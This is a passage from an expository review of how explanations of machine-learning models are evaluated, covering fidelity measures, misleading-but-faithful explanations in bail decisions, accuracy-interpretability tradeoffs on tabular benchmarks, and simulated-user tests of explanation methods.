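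Rawal and colleagues also object to scores like PGI, which are calculated by altering inputs at random. Someone can design an explanation method to minimise the error on any measure of how well importance values predict a model's response to artificial changes. When the changes are random and the errors are squared, that method is essentially LIME. In their view, a high score would then show only that the explanation and the test made similar assumptions.

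To calculate AXE, researchers take the n inputs that the explanation ranks highest for a case. They find the k cases most similar to it on those inputs alone and take a vote among the black box's outputs for those k cases. The explanation succeeds if the result matches the black box's output for the original case. AXE is the share of cases in which the explanation succeeds.

Suppose the lender's explanation ranks debt as the most important input for everyone, and k is three. Applicant I's nearest neighbours on debt are H, J and G. The black box denied H and J and approved G, so the majority vote is "deny", which matches the black box's decision about I. Repeating this for all ten applicants, without counting any applicant as their own neighbour, gives eight matches. The two misses are G and H, who are on either side of the debt level where the black box's decisions switch between approval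 and denial.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to fool LIME or SHAP. The models based their decisions on race or sex alone, but caused the explanation method to name an irrelevant input, called a foil. A good score should rank the true explanation above those that name a foil. AXE ranked it first in all ten combinations of dataset, model and number of foils, while PGI failed in three and PGU in seven. On German credit data, with a model built to fool LIME, AXE gave the true explanation 1.00 and the foil 0.68, while PGI wrongly scored the foil higher, at 0.15 against 0.03.

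This is good evidence against relying on PGI and PGU when someone may have tampered with the model, but weaker evidence that AXE finds a model's reasons. The foils scored between 0.68 and 0.77, so they were not close substitutes for race or sex. If the adversary had chosen an input that closely tracked race, the neighbours' votes would have been almost as accurate. AXE can't show which of two perfectly correlated inputs the model uses, because both give the same neighbours when they are on the same scale. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* accepts the same objection to its own approach, that an unfaithful explanation can predict well for the wrong reasons.

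A high base rate can also inflate AXE scores. If the black box approves 90% of applicants, nearly any five neighbours will be mostly approvals, so even an explanation that names shoe size would score about 0.89. Rawal and colleagues allow other measures in place of simple accuracy, and kappa would remove this inflation.

### A perfect score and a false reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation can match a black box perfectly and still mislead. They assume that people trust a model if its explanation includes the inputs they want, leaves out the ones they object to, and has high enough fidelity. An explanation misleads if people who see it judge the model differently than they would if they saw the model itself.

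The proof needs only two inputs. Let x₁ be an acceptable one and x₂ a prohibited one, such as race, recorded as numbers on the same scale. Let x₁ follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and let x₂ = x₁ for every person. The black box B and the explanation E are

B = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

E = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The disagreement rate is the probability that B and E differ. They differ only if one of x₁ and x₂ is negative and the other is not, which never happens because x₁ and x₂ are equal. The disagreement rate is therefore zero, and fidelity is 1. But B uses only the prohibited input and E only the acceptable one, so people would trust the model after seeing E and reject it after seeing B. Testing more people would not help, since x₂ = x₁ for all of them, and kappa would also be 1.

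Fidelity can be high even when inputs are imperfectly correlated, as real inputs usually are. If x₁ and x₂ are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, they have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which is the fidelity here. A correlation of 0.95 gives a fidelity of 0.90, and 0.99 gives about 0.955.

A second theorem covers more complicated models. Let d be the disagreement between the black box and its best simple explanation. Let r be the disagreement between the black box and the best model with acceptable inputs. Finally, let a be the fidelity lost when an explanation of that acceptable model must itself be acceptable. Some acceptable explanation then disagrees with the original black box in at most

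d + 2r + a

of cases. The proof chains the disagreements together, because if two models differ on a case, at least one of them must differ from any third model. If d and r are both 0.01 and a is 0.005, an explanation that hides the prohibited input can reach a fidelity of at least 0.965. The danger is greatest when the permitted inputs contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited one, as postcodes often do for race.

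### Would law students trust the model?

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations would fool people who knew the subject. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted the model to use prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court.

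Using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, the researchers built a model that used race and gender but ignored the two facts that the students wanted most. It was right 83.3% of the time. The model was a short set of rules, so some participants could read it directly. The researchers also built three explanations and chose which of the four facts each would contain.

In the main study, 41 of the students were randomly assigned to see either the model's own rules or one explanation. They said whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it" based on what they saw.

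| What participants saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with both wanted facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The three explanations differed by at most 1.6 percentage points in fidelity but by 78 points in the trust they produced. Participants' written reasons confirmed that they mostly looked for race and gender. Those who saw neither in their explanation trusted a model that nearly everyone rejected after reading its rules, even though all participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

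Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give the group sizes, but 41 people in four groups makes about ten in each, so 9.1% and 10% probably mean one person each. With groups of ten, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as one person against nine in only about one in a thousand studies. The difference between 70% and 88% is about two people, too few to show that adding the wanted facts increased trust. The researchers also designed the model to be objectionable and two of the explanations to conceal that. The study therefore shows that people can be fooled this way, but not how often ordinary explanation methods fool them by accident.

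The six remaining students could explore several explanations of the model, using a tool that can show, for example, how a model treats defendants of different races. One of the six (16.7%) trusted the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that this is close to the 9.1% among those who saw the model itself. But with only six people, the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 64%, and the students were not a randomly chosen comparison group. The idea is promising but needs a larger test.

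### Matching the answers or finding the reasons

An explanation can match a model's outputs without giving the model's true reasons. A bank that wants to forecast how many applications its black box will refuse can use an explanation that relies on the wrong input, as long as the correlations hold. A refused applicant who asks whether the lender used her race needs an explanation that identifies the inputs the model actually used. Dembinsky and colleagues define fidelity as reflecting the model's true reasoning, and cite work showing that models with the same outputs can have radically different inner workings.

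The most direct test of a reason is to change one input and hold the rest fixed. In the two-input proof, suppose a person has x₁ = x₂ = 1. Changing x₂ to −1 changes the black box's answer but not the explanation's, while changing x₁ to −1 does the reverse. The explanation fails both tests despite its perfect fidelity. In the bail study, the model's rules labelled defendants with no prior convictions "not risky" if they were not African American, and labelled African American men who paid no rent "risky". For a man with no prior convictions who paid no rent, changing only his race can therefore change the model's answer, and the explanation without race could not show this.

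This test conflicts with Rawal and colleagues' requirement to use only real data, since a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 never occurs in the data. That requirement is too strict for questions about reasons, because an input can be possible without appearing in the data. A person could move to a different postcode and keep the same debt, but could not have $900 in monthly debt repayments and no debt. Researchers can keep to changes that produce possible inputs, and should check that the answer does not depend on one odd combination.

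When two inputs are imperfectly correlated, real cases can also show which one the black box uses. Suppose the black box decides by postcode, the explanation names debt, and the two give the same answer for 950 of 1,000 applicants. Overall fidelity is 0.95, but it is zero among the 50 applicants for whom debt and postcode give different answers. Only those 50 cases can distinguish the two inputs, so researchers should deliberately look for such cases and report their results separately.

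Changing one input at a time still misses reasons that are each enough to produce the same decision, such as the applicant's high debt and missed payments. Researchers can find such reasons by changing the inputs together, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs.

Some researchers look for the features a neural network computes and intervene on those directly. *Parasite Features* (2026) warns that even this can mislead. One direction in the network's internal state may separate two groups of inputs, while a different direction changes the output when researchers intervene on it. A spurious link between the two can pass the intervention test even though the network doesn't use it as a feature.

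## How can fidelity and performance be weighed against each other?

A lender that has measured fidelity still has to decide what to give up for more of it. It might have to accept worse decisions, a longer explanation, or an explanation that its officers can't use well. These tradeoffs come from different choices, though people often discuss them as one.

### Accuracy, length and usability

Replacing a black box with a transparent model can make decisions less accurate. Explaining the black box with a surrogate doesn't change its decisions, but a short surrogate usually matches them less often than a long one, as Vilone and Longo found with their census data.

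A more faithful explanation can also be harder to use. Suppose a long list of rules matches the black box for 93% of applicants and a short list for 80%, and an officer uses one of them to predict the black box's decisions. If she applies the short list perfectly, she is right 80% of the time. If she misreads the long list for 15% of applicants, at random, she is right

0.93 × 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.15 = 0.80

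of the time, because a misreading helps her only where the list was wrong. The extra fidelity has gained her nothing, and with a few more slips she would do worse with the better explanation. Something similar happened with the apartment prices, where people who saw the model's exact workings corrected its worst price less than people who saw no workings.

These losses are easy to confuse because people often avoid one by accepting another. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes that many practitioners prefer to keep a black box's accuracy and construct explanations afterwards. *Improving Explanations* (2026) warns that some of these explanations may be less faithful. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, in a 2019 paper also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, judge predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy (their term for fidelity) and relevance to a human audience separately.

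### Frontiers, minimums and weights

In this invented example, a lender has three options. With either surrogate, the decisions are still the black box's.

| Option | Accuracy of decisions | Fidelity of explanation | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box with short surrogate | 0.92 | 0.80 | 5 |
| Black box with long surrogate | 0.92 | 0.93 | 60 |
| Transparent model | 0.89 | 1 | 12 |

The lender can begin by discarding any option that another matches or beats on every measure and beats on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. If only accuracy and fidelity matter, the lender discards the short surrogate because the long one is equally accurate and more faithful. If length matters too, all three options remain. The lender doesn't have to weight the measures to find the frontier, but it often leaves several options and no way to choose between them.

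The lender could also set a minimum for one measure and maximise the other. If fidelity must be at least 0.90, the long surrogate is the most accurate qualifying option. If it must be at least 0.95, only the transparent model qualifies. This method suits legal requirements, but it rules out an option with a fidelity of 0.899 while accepting one with 0.900.

A weighted score instead puts a price on every loss of fidelity:

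score = accuracy − w(1 − fidelity)

The short surrogate scores 0.92 − 0.20w, the long one scores 0.92 − 0.07w, and the transparent model scores 0.89 for any w. The transparent model scores higher than the short surrogate when w is above 0.03/0.20 = 0.15, and higher than the long one when w is above 0.03/0.07, or about 0.43. The score doesn't include length, so the short surrogate never scores higher than the long one.

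A weighted score can also rule out a reasonable compromise without anyone noticing. Suppose the lender finds a simpler black box with an accuracy of 0.90 and a surrogate that matches it 95% of the time. This option is on the frontier for accuracy and fidelity, but no value of w selects it. It beats the long surrogate only when w is above 1, and the transparent model beats it once w is above 0.2. A lender that required a fidelity of at least 0.95 and then maximised accuracy would choose it.

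### Who can say what w should be?

The weight is easier to judge in terms of the number of people affected. Out of 1,000 applicants, the transparent model makes 30 more wrong decisions than the black box, while the long surrogate gives 70 people an explanation that doesn't match their decision. Choosing the transparent model therefore makes sense only if a mismatched explanation is at least 30/70, or 0.43, times as bad as a wrong decision.

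How bad an unfaithful explanation is depends on its purpose. A manager who uses the surrogate to forecast next month's refusals may hardly care which applicants it gets wrong, as long as the errors cancel out, so she can defend a w near zero. A refused applicant who receives a false reason may spend a year paying off a debt that never counted against him, so he has grounds for a much higher w. Where the law entitles him to an accurate reason, a regulator can justify a minimum fidelity that no gain in accuracy can offset. In Rosenfeld's imaginary example of XYZ's cancer detector, doctors and patients might reasonably say that a missed cancer is far worse than a misleading picture.

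Part of w can be measured. If each mismatched explanation causes officers to make 0.2 extra wrong decisions on average, w should be at least 0.2 for accuracy alone. That would be enough to reject the short surrogate but not the long one. A user study could estimate the number of extra wrong decisions, but not what the lender owes an applicant who was correctly refused and given a false reason.

Philosophers disagree about how much moral judgement such choices need. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that once the purpose and setting are well specified, either some model achieves both accuracy and interpretability or one option is clearly better on grounds of knowledge alone. They describe the opposing view, that only moral or social values can settle the balance between the two, as widely held. Their argument works for the manager's forecast and for the part of w that a user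 study can measure. It works less well for the applicant, whose complaint is partly that he was treated unfairly.

Developers who want to sell a black box are poorly placed to choose w. They can publish the values at which the ranking changes, here 0.15 and 0.43, as with the constants in Rosenfeld's penalties, and leave the choice to the people who bear the consequences. They should also say how they measured fidelity. If the long surrogate matches 93% of decisions but always relies on the wrong inputs, the formula will penalize it for only 70 false explanations in 1,000, although all 1,000 are false.

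### A composite score and its weights

Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, published a weighted score for algorithms that produce rules. These models are all transparent, so fidelity plays no part in it. The score combines:

- predictivity, which is 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a naive guess, such as always predicting the average
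- stability, which is the overlap between the rules that an algorithm learns from two separate samples (twice the number of shared rules, divided by the total number in both sets)
- simplicity, which is the total length of the shortest rule set in the comparison divided by the total length of this one.

Each part runs from 0 to 1 and gets a weight of one third. Margot and Luta tried five algorithms on six datasets where the task was to predict a number. The table gives their averages for three of the algorithms on a dataset about the performance of 209 computers.

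| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| NodeHarvest | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| RuleFit | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

SIRUS has the best final score on this dataset, as it does on all six, even though it removes less than half of the naive guess's error. RuleFit removes 95% of that error but ranks last of the five algorithms. Someone who sees only the final scores would not learn that SIRUS predicts worst on this dataset.

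Which method ranks first depends heavily on the weights. If predictivity's weight rises from 0.33 to just above 0.36, with the others sharing the rest equally, NodeHarvest overtakes SIRUS. Above about 0.60, RuleFit ranks first. Margot and Luta report very similar results when they weight each part by the inverse of its variance, but that is also a statistical convention and is not based on what a user needs. They leave the best choice of weights to future work.

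Like Rosenfeld's metrics, this score can be high for a useless rule. A single rule that predicts the average for every computer has a predictivity of 0, but its stability and simplicity are both 1, so it scores 0.67, higher than all five algorithms.

Another problem is that simplicity is scored relative to the shortest rule set, so adding an algorithm can change how the others rank. If a sixth algorithm joined the comparison with rules half as long in total as the shortest existing set, every other simplicity score would halve. NodeHarvest would then score 0.55 overall and SIRUS 0.53, so they would swap places although neither had changed. Margot and Luta acknowledge that their score is meaningful only within the set of algorithms compared, and that it treats 100 rules with one condition each like one rule with 100 conditions.

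A weight with a unit is easier to argue about. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin describes a method that searches for the logical model with the smallest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, the method accepts one more percentage point of error on the training data to shorten the model by one rule. Rosenfeld's penalty for rules has the same form. A loan officer could judge whether that trade-off seems fair, but she would struggle to explain why 0.1 of stability should be worth 0.1 of predictivity.

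### Rudin's case against the tradeoff

If transparent models were as accurate as black boxes, the weight w would hardly matter, because the transparent model would score higher at any value above zero. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She limits the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or number of previous convictions. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference between complex models and much simpler ones once the data is well prepared.

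Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. A computer-generated list of three rules predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives. The list may have an advantage in practice, because court staff make typing errors. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of COMPAS forms, which have 130 entries, will contain at least one mistake.

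Rudin also argues that readable models help people improve the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records dating to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly and exposed false assumptions. The team's most accurate models were sparse. A benchmark that gives every algorithm the same finished table would not measure this benefit.

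These examples show that the tradeoff isn't universal, but they don't show how often it occurs. Matching COMPAS also doesn't prove that three rules can match a strong machine-learning model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and by Rudin's account it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

### Would a perfect explanation make the black box unnecessary?

Rudin objects to surrogates because an imperfect explanation can't be trusted and a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary.

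The second half is sound for a surrogate that reproduces the whole model and is short enough to read, because that surrogate would be a transparent model with no loss of accuracy. But many explanations cover only one decision, and they can be right about it without being able to replace the model. For example, a decision tree that asks each applicant ten yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endings, too many for anyone to study, but each refusal follows from ten answers. Rudin accepts that a large logical model can have small explanations, and counts such models as interpretable. A neural network has no such sequence of answers to read, so someone has to test whether a short explanation of its decision is true.

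An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. "Your debt counted against you more than anything else" may be true, but a lender couldn't decide loan applications with that information alone. Rudin separately objects that explanations like this may leave out too much to be useful. She shows two heat maps of one photograph that look essentially the same, though one explains why the photograph might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute.

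Under the first half of the dilemma, any error is a reason to reject the explanation. In the lender's case, rejecting the long surrogate for its 70 mismatches means accepting 30 more wrong decisions. That may well be the right choice, but it assumes that w is above 0.43, which can't be settled by logic alone. If the accuracy gap were only 0.001, a w above 0.014 would be enough, and few people would defend the black box. How far Rudin's argument applies in practice therefore depends on the size of the gap.

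Her proposals for regulation reflect this. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a transparent model performed equally well, but the lender could still keep a black box that performed three points better. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task, so that others could judge whether the gap justified the loss of transparency.

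### Transparent models and black boxes on tabular data

The largest recent comparison is *TabArena*, a public leaderboard for models that work with data in tables. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training cases. One of the models is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a transparent model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus terms for some pairs of inputs. A person can see from the curve for debt how much each level of debt adds to the risk.

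*TabAbax* (2026), a report by the developers of a competing black box, reproduces the leaderboard as of October 2026. The Kumo-Tabular entry is a foundation model, a network trained in advance on many tables. The other entries are tuned versions that average several models.

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Black box | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | Black box | 1,411 | 17.1% |
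| EBM | Transparent | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | Black box | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear models | Transparent | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo ratings come from chess and predict how often one method will beat another. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. By the same formula, the EBM should lose to LightGBM about 71% of the time and to Kumo-Tabular about 98% of the time.

A method can win often but by small margins, so the size of the gap needs a separate measure. *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines a method's improvability as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than its own on each dataset, averaged over the datasets. Converting these averages into comparisons between two methods is only approximate, but they suggest that LightGBM's error is about 4% lower than the EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's about 17% lower. If the error is one minus the AUC, a 17% cut would raise an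 AUC of 0.900 to about 0.917.

On these data, the transparent EBM predicts slightly less well than LightGBM and falls further behind the newest black boxes. But it beats the random forest, so giving up transparency doesn't guarantee better predictions. The EBM does relatively worse on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number, with an improvability of 16.4% against 10.6% for LightGBM and 0.7% for Kumo-Tabular.

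The averages hide large differences between datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an EBM with several black boxes on a health survey. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost's boosted trees 0.8439, and TabICL, a foundation model, 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.005 would be too small to matter, and by that standard the EBM was no worse than any competitor. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

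In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models, the family that includes EBMs, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is no strict tradeoff between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This fits the leaderboard, where black boxes usually, but not always, win. Developers of new transparent networks report similarly small gaps. *XNNTab* (2025) matched a leading black box, XGBoost, on two datasets and fell slightly below it on three, and *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes its additive network as comparable to its black-box counterpart. In both cases the developers tested their own models, so they had a reason to look for favourable results.

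The performance gap between black boxes and transparent models also depends on which transparent model is used in the comparison. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, clearly led, and linear models came near the bottom. In yes-or-no tasks, no stable ranking emerged. The study included no black boxes, so it can't measure the gap, but it suggests that testing only a linear model would exaggerate it.

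Transparent models also differ in how easy they are to read. An EBM with 40 curves is harder to understand than three rules about age and prior offences, and the leaderboard's best EBM entry averages several EBMs. Billa and colleagues decided not to compare interpretability across model families because they saw no consistent and objective way to do it. The benchmarks therefore measure how much accuracy is lost with a particular model, but not how much understanding the user gains.

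Rudin could fairly object that these benchmarks use fixed datasets. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not construct new inputs from the data, and that doing so could change the ranking. An analyst who finds an error in the records by reading an EBM's curves, and corrects it, might improve the EBM by more than the 4% that separates it from LightGBM. But she could then train LightGBM on the corrected records too, so the gap might remain.

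### Images and language

We can infer little about images and text from results on tabular data. In a table, each column already has a meaning, so a model that adds up the effects of age and debt is readable and fairly accurate. A single pixel means almost nothing, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. A model that added up a separate effect for each pixel would be simple in form, but a radiologist would learn very little from its curves, and it would probably predict badly. Erickson and colleagues excluded datasets derived from images when it was unclear whether tabular methods were a sensible choice.

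Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She maintains that designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having a model compare a new case with earlier ones. Such a model is more transparent than an ordinary network but much less so than a short list of rules. Even if it were as accurate as the ordinary network, that would not show that a model can be fully transparent without losing accuracy.

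The comparison is harder to set up for language models. The benchmarks score each model on a single prediction with a known right answer, but a language model writes long texts that can be good or bad in many ways, and no model small enough to read can do the same work. Researchers can instead replace parts of a language model with more readable ones and measure how much its performance drops. XYZ's cancer detector also works with images, so the narrow performance gaps on tabular data give no reason to expect that a transparent model would come close to its 99.5%.

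## Can the benefit of an explanation be measured without asking its users?

The lender's weight w depends partly on how many extra wrong decisions a poor explanation causes, and estimating that number seems to require a user study. Researchers have tried to reduce the expense by calculating how much any explanation could help with a task, and by using a computer program in place of the user.

### How much room is there to help?

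*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it improves decisions. The researcher first defines the task by its available actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is right, and a score for each combination of action and fact. For the lender, the actions are approving and denying, and the unknown fact is whether the applicant would repay. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

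The framework then uses an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. The baseline is her average score when she knows only how common each outcome is, and the benchmark is her average score when she also sees the features of each case (two per file in this invented example).

| Applicants | Number | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
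| Low debt, steady job | 40 | 36 |
| Low debt, no steady job | 20 | 8 |
| High debt, steady job | 20 | 12 |
| High debt, no steady job | 20 | 4 |

Altogether, 60 of the 100 applicants would repay. If the ideal decision-maker knows only that, she approves everyone and scores 0.60. With the files, she approves people with steady jobs and denies the rest, which is right for 36 + 12 + 12 + 16 = 76 applicants. The theoretic value of explanation is

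benchmark − baseline = 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16

This value is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the features and the model's output can't raise the ideal decision-maker's score, because she already gets everything useful out of the features. An explanation can help only people who use the file imperfectly, and it can raise their score to 0.76 at most.

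Real officers already use part of the file. Suppose they approve everyone with low debt and deny everyone with high debt, which is right for 44 + 24 = 68 applicants. The framework asks how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she saw only the officers' decisions. Here she can do no better than follow them, so she also scores 0.68. The human-complementary value is what remains to be gained:

0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08

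The behavioural value is how much officers' scores actually improve when they see an explanation. If the lender shows explanations to a random half of the officers, and that half scores 0.70 while the rest score 0.68, the behavioural value is 0.02, a quarter of the possible improvement.

| Quantity | Example | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | None |
| Benchmark | 0.76 | None |
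| Theoretic value | 0.16 | None |
| Human-complementary value | 0.08 | Decisions without explanations |
| Behavioural value | 0.02 | Decisions with and without explanations |

All five quantities require the right answers for a set of past cases, and lenders seldom have those answers for people they denied. Someone also has to choose the scores. If a default costs the lender ten times as much as a lost customer, the ideal decision-maker will deny more people and every figure in the table will change.

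The benchmark is also too low if officers know things that aren't in the file, for example because they interview applicants. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the officers' decisions to the features and, if the ideal decision-maker's score rises, using the higher score as the benchmark. For images and text, a simple calculation would set the benchmark too high. Nearly every X-ray is unique, so the calculation would treat each one as perfectly predicting its own diagnosis. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and test the groups on new data, so the benchmark depends somewhat on the grouping.

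### Predicting a disappointing study

Suppose 97 of every 100 applicants repay, so approving everyone scores 0.97, and perfect use of the files would score 0.98. No explanation could then raise the score by more than 0.01, so the lender could skip the user study.

Researchers can also estimate how much information an explanation would add to people's decisions. In the example with 100 applicants, an explanation that mentions only debt adds nothing, because the officers already go by debt. One that states whether the applicant has a steady job would let the ideal decision-maker improve on the officers' decisions by the full 0.08.

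Guo and colleagues tried this on two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions contained only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Highlighted words and similar reviews both added useful information and raised accuracy by 10 and 8 percentage points, respectively. In the other, Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, all but one kind of explanation added almost nothing to what people's decisions already contained, and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

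Guo and colleagues conclude that their framework would have predicted the second result. That is plausible, but they already knew the result, and their evidence is weaker than a true upper limit because an explanation with little information can still help someone make better use of the review itself. Their own example is a warning that a model is often wrong, which contains nothing about the case at hand but may lead people to rely more on their own knowledge. Only a small human-complementary value would rule out a large benefit of that kind.

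The behavioural value also includes the presence effect. In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for the real highlights. The content effect was therefore about 3 points, but both figures are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

Neither a high value nor a large content effect shows that an explanation is true of the black box. To study what people learn about the black box, a researcher has to use a task that involves working out a fact about it. Guo and colleagues used such a task in a third test, which was to decide whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed features from inside the model. Listing one or two features did not improve accuracy, but listing five raised it by 4 points. A language model, Qwen3-14B, made the decisions instead of people.

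### Models that learn from explanations

Researchers had been replacing users with models for some years. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) train student models to predict the outputs of a teacher, the model being explained. One student learns from examples of the teacher's answers, and another learns from the same examples with explanations attached. Both then predict the teacher's answers to new cases without explanations. If the second student does better, the explanations helped it learn something that applies to new cases.

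The size of the improvement is easier to judge as a share of the student's errors:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A student that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 cuts its error rate from 0.40 to 0.30, a normalised gain of 25%. A rise from 0.90 to 0.925 is also a normalised gain of 25%, although it is only a quarter as large in percentage points.

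Pruthi and colleagues' main teacher was BERT, a language model they had trained to tell whether film reviews were positive. Each explanation marked the 10% of words that a given method scored as most important. Training penalized the student for attending to other words. The table shows how often one student, a separate copy of BERT, matched the teacher after training.

| Words marked in training | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
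|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random words | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| The teacher's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The explanations in the last row are the teacher's attention weights, which it uses to combine words. They removed 28% of the student's errors with 1,000 reviews and 35% with 2,000. The student was trained to copy attention, which could have favored these explanations, but attention also did well when students instead had to predict which words were marked, including students with no attention mechanism.

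LIME did not help this student, although it had the best scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the tests that remove or keep the marked words. Pruthi and colleagues say it scored well because it is fitted to altered sentences much like the ones in those tests.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the student and how it is trained. Rankings from different setups had an average agreement of 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In one test with a simpler student, even random words raised accuracy from 71.1% to 75.8%. If that rise was more than chance, tests with simulated users need a placebo group as well.

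### Programs that do the user's task

People also use explanations for tasks other than predicting the black box. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a program, which they call an agent, to do whatever task a user study would set. They generate many examples of the task, each with the information a participant would see and the right answer. They then train one agent for each kind of explanation and test it on new examples.

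In one task, the agent had to predict whether a model's output would rise if a particular input increased. In another, it was given a model's outputs for many people and had to detect a flaw in the model's training data. The researchers created this flaw by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as can happen when an analyst fills in missing values.

| Explanation given to the agent | Effect of raising an input | Flaw in the training data |
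|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.3% |
| LIME | 99.7% | 75.9% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 100% |
| Curves of an additive model | 63.5% | 100% |

LIME was far better for the first task and SHAP for the second. The first result makes sense because LIME's coefficients reflect the effect of small changes to an input. SHAP scores the effect of an input's current value, which may have raised the output even if increasing it further would lower the output.

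The result also depended on how many explanations the agent saw at once. When it saw explanations for only one person at a time, the agent using SHAP detected the flaw 63.2% of the time, so a user study that showed one explanation at a time would probably have found SHAP unhelpful. Chen and colleagues recommend using agents to screen explanations in this way before a user study. In their own user studies, people did best with the same explanations as the agents but were much less accurate. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) likewise found that agents' results matched those of people in an earlier fraud-detection study, with no significant difference between three explanation methods in either case.

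### When the explanation gives away the answer

Chen and colleagues also had agents predict a model's output for a case while seeing the explanation of that same output. With LIME, their accuracy rose from 88.7% to 100%. But adding up LIME's coefficients gives an estimate of the output, so the agents may have learned only to read the answer off the explanation.

Researchers call this problem leakage. The text "The system denied this application because it decided to deny it" would let anyone predict the decision perfectly without learning anything about the next applicant. Leakage can also be hard to see. Pruthi and colleagues tested a "trivial" explanation that marked the first words of a review if the teacher's answer was positive and the next words if it was negative, so anyone who noticed the pattern could work out every answer.

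The simplest protection is to withhold explanations during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues did. With 1,000 reviews, their trivial explanations then reduced the student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%, because the student had learned from them to look at meaningless words.

If users will have explanations in front of them in practice, researchers may want to show them during the test and adjust for leakage afterwards. They can first check whether a predictor that sees only the explanation can name the answer. They then calculate the gain separately for explanations that give the answer away and explanations that don't, and average the two. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 0.40, while the other 20 raise it by 0.05. The ordinary average gain is

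0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33

while the adjusted gain is (0.40 + 0.05)/2 = 0.225. Even this gives leaking explanations half of the weight, so the 0.05 is worth reporting separately. Pruthi and colleagues criticise an adjusted metric that Peter Hase and others published in 2020, because it is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be high if all but one do.

Researchers can also test the predictor on a different case. If it already has the black box's decision to deny applicant H, an explanation that only repeats the denial won't help it predict the decision about a similar applicant with less debt. Testing on a different case is now the usual way to evaluate language models' explanations of their own outputs.

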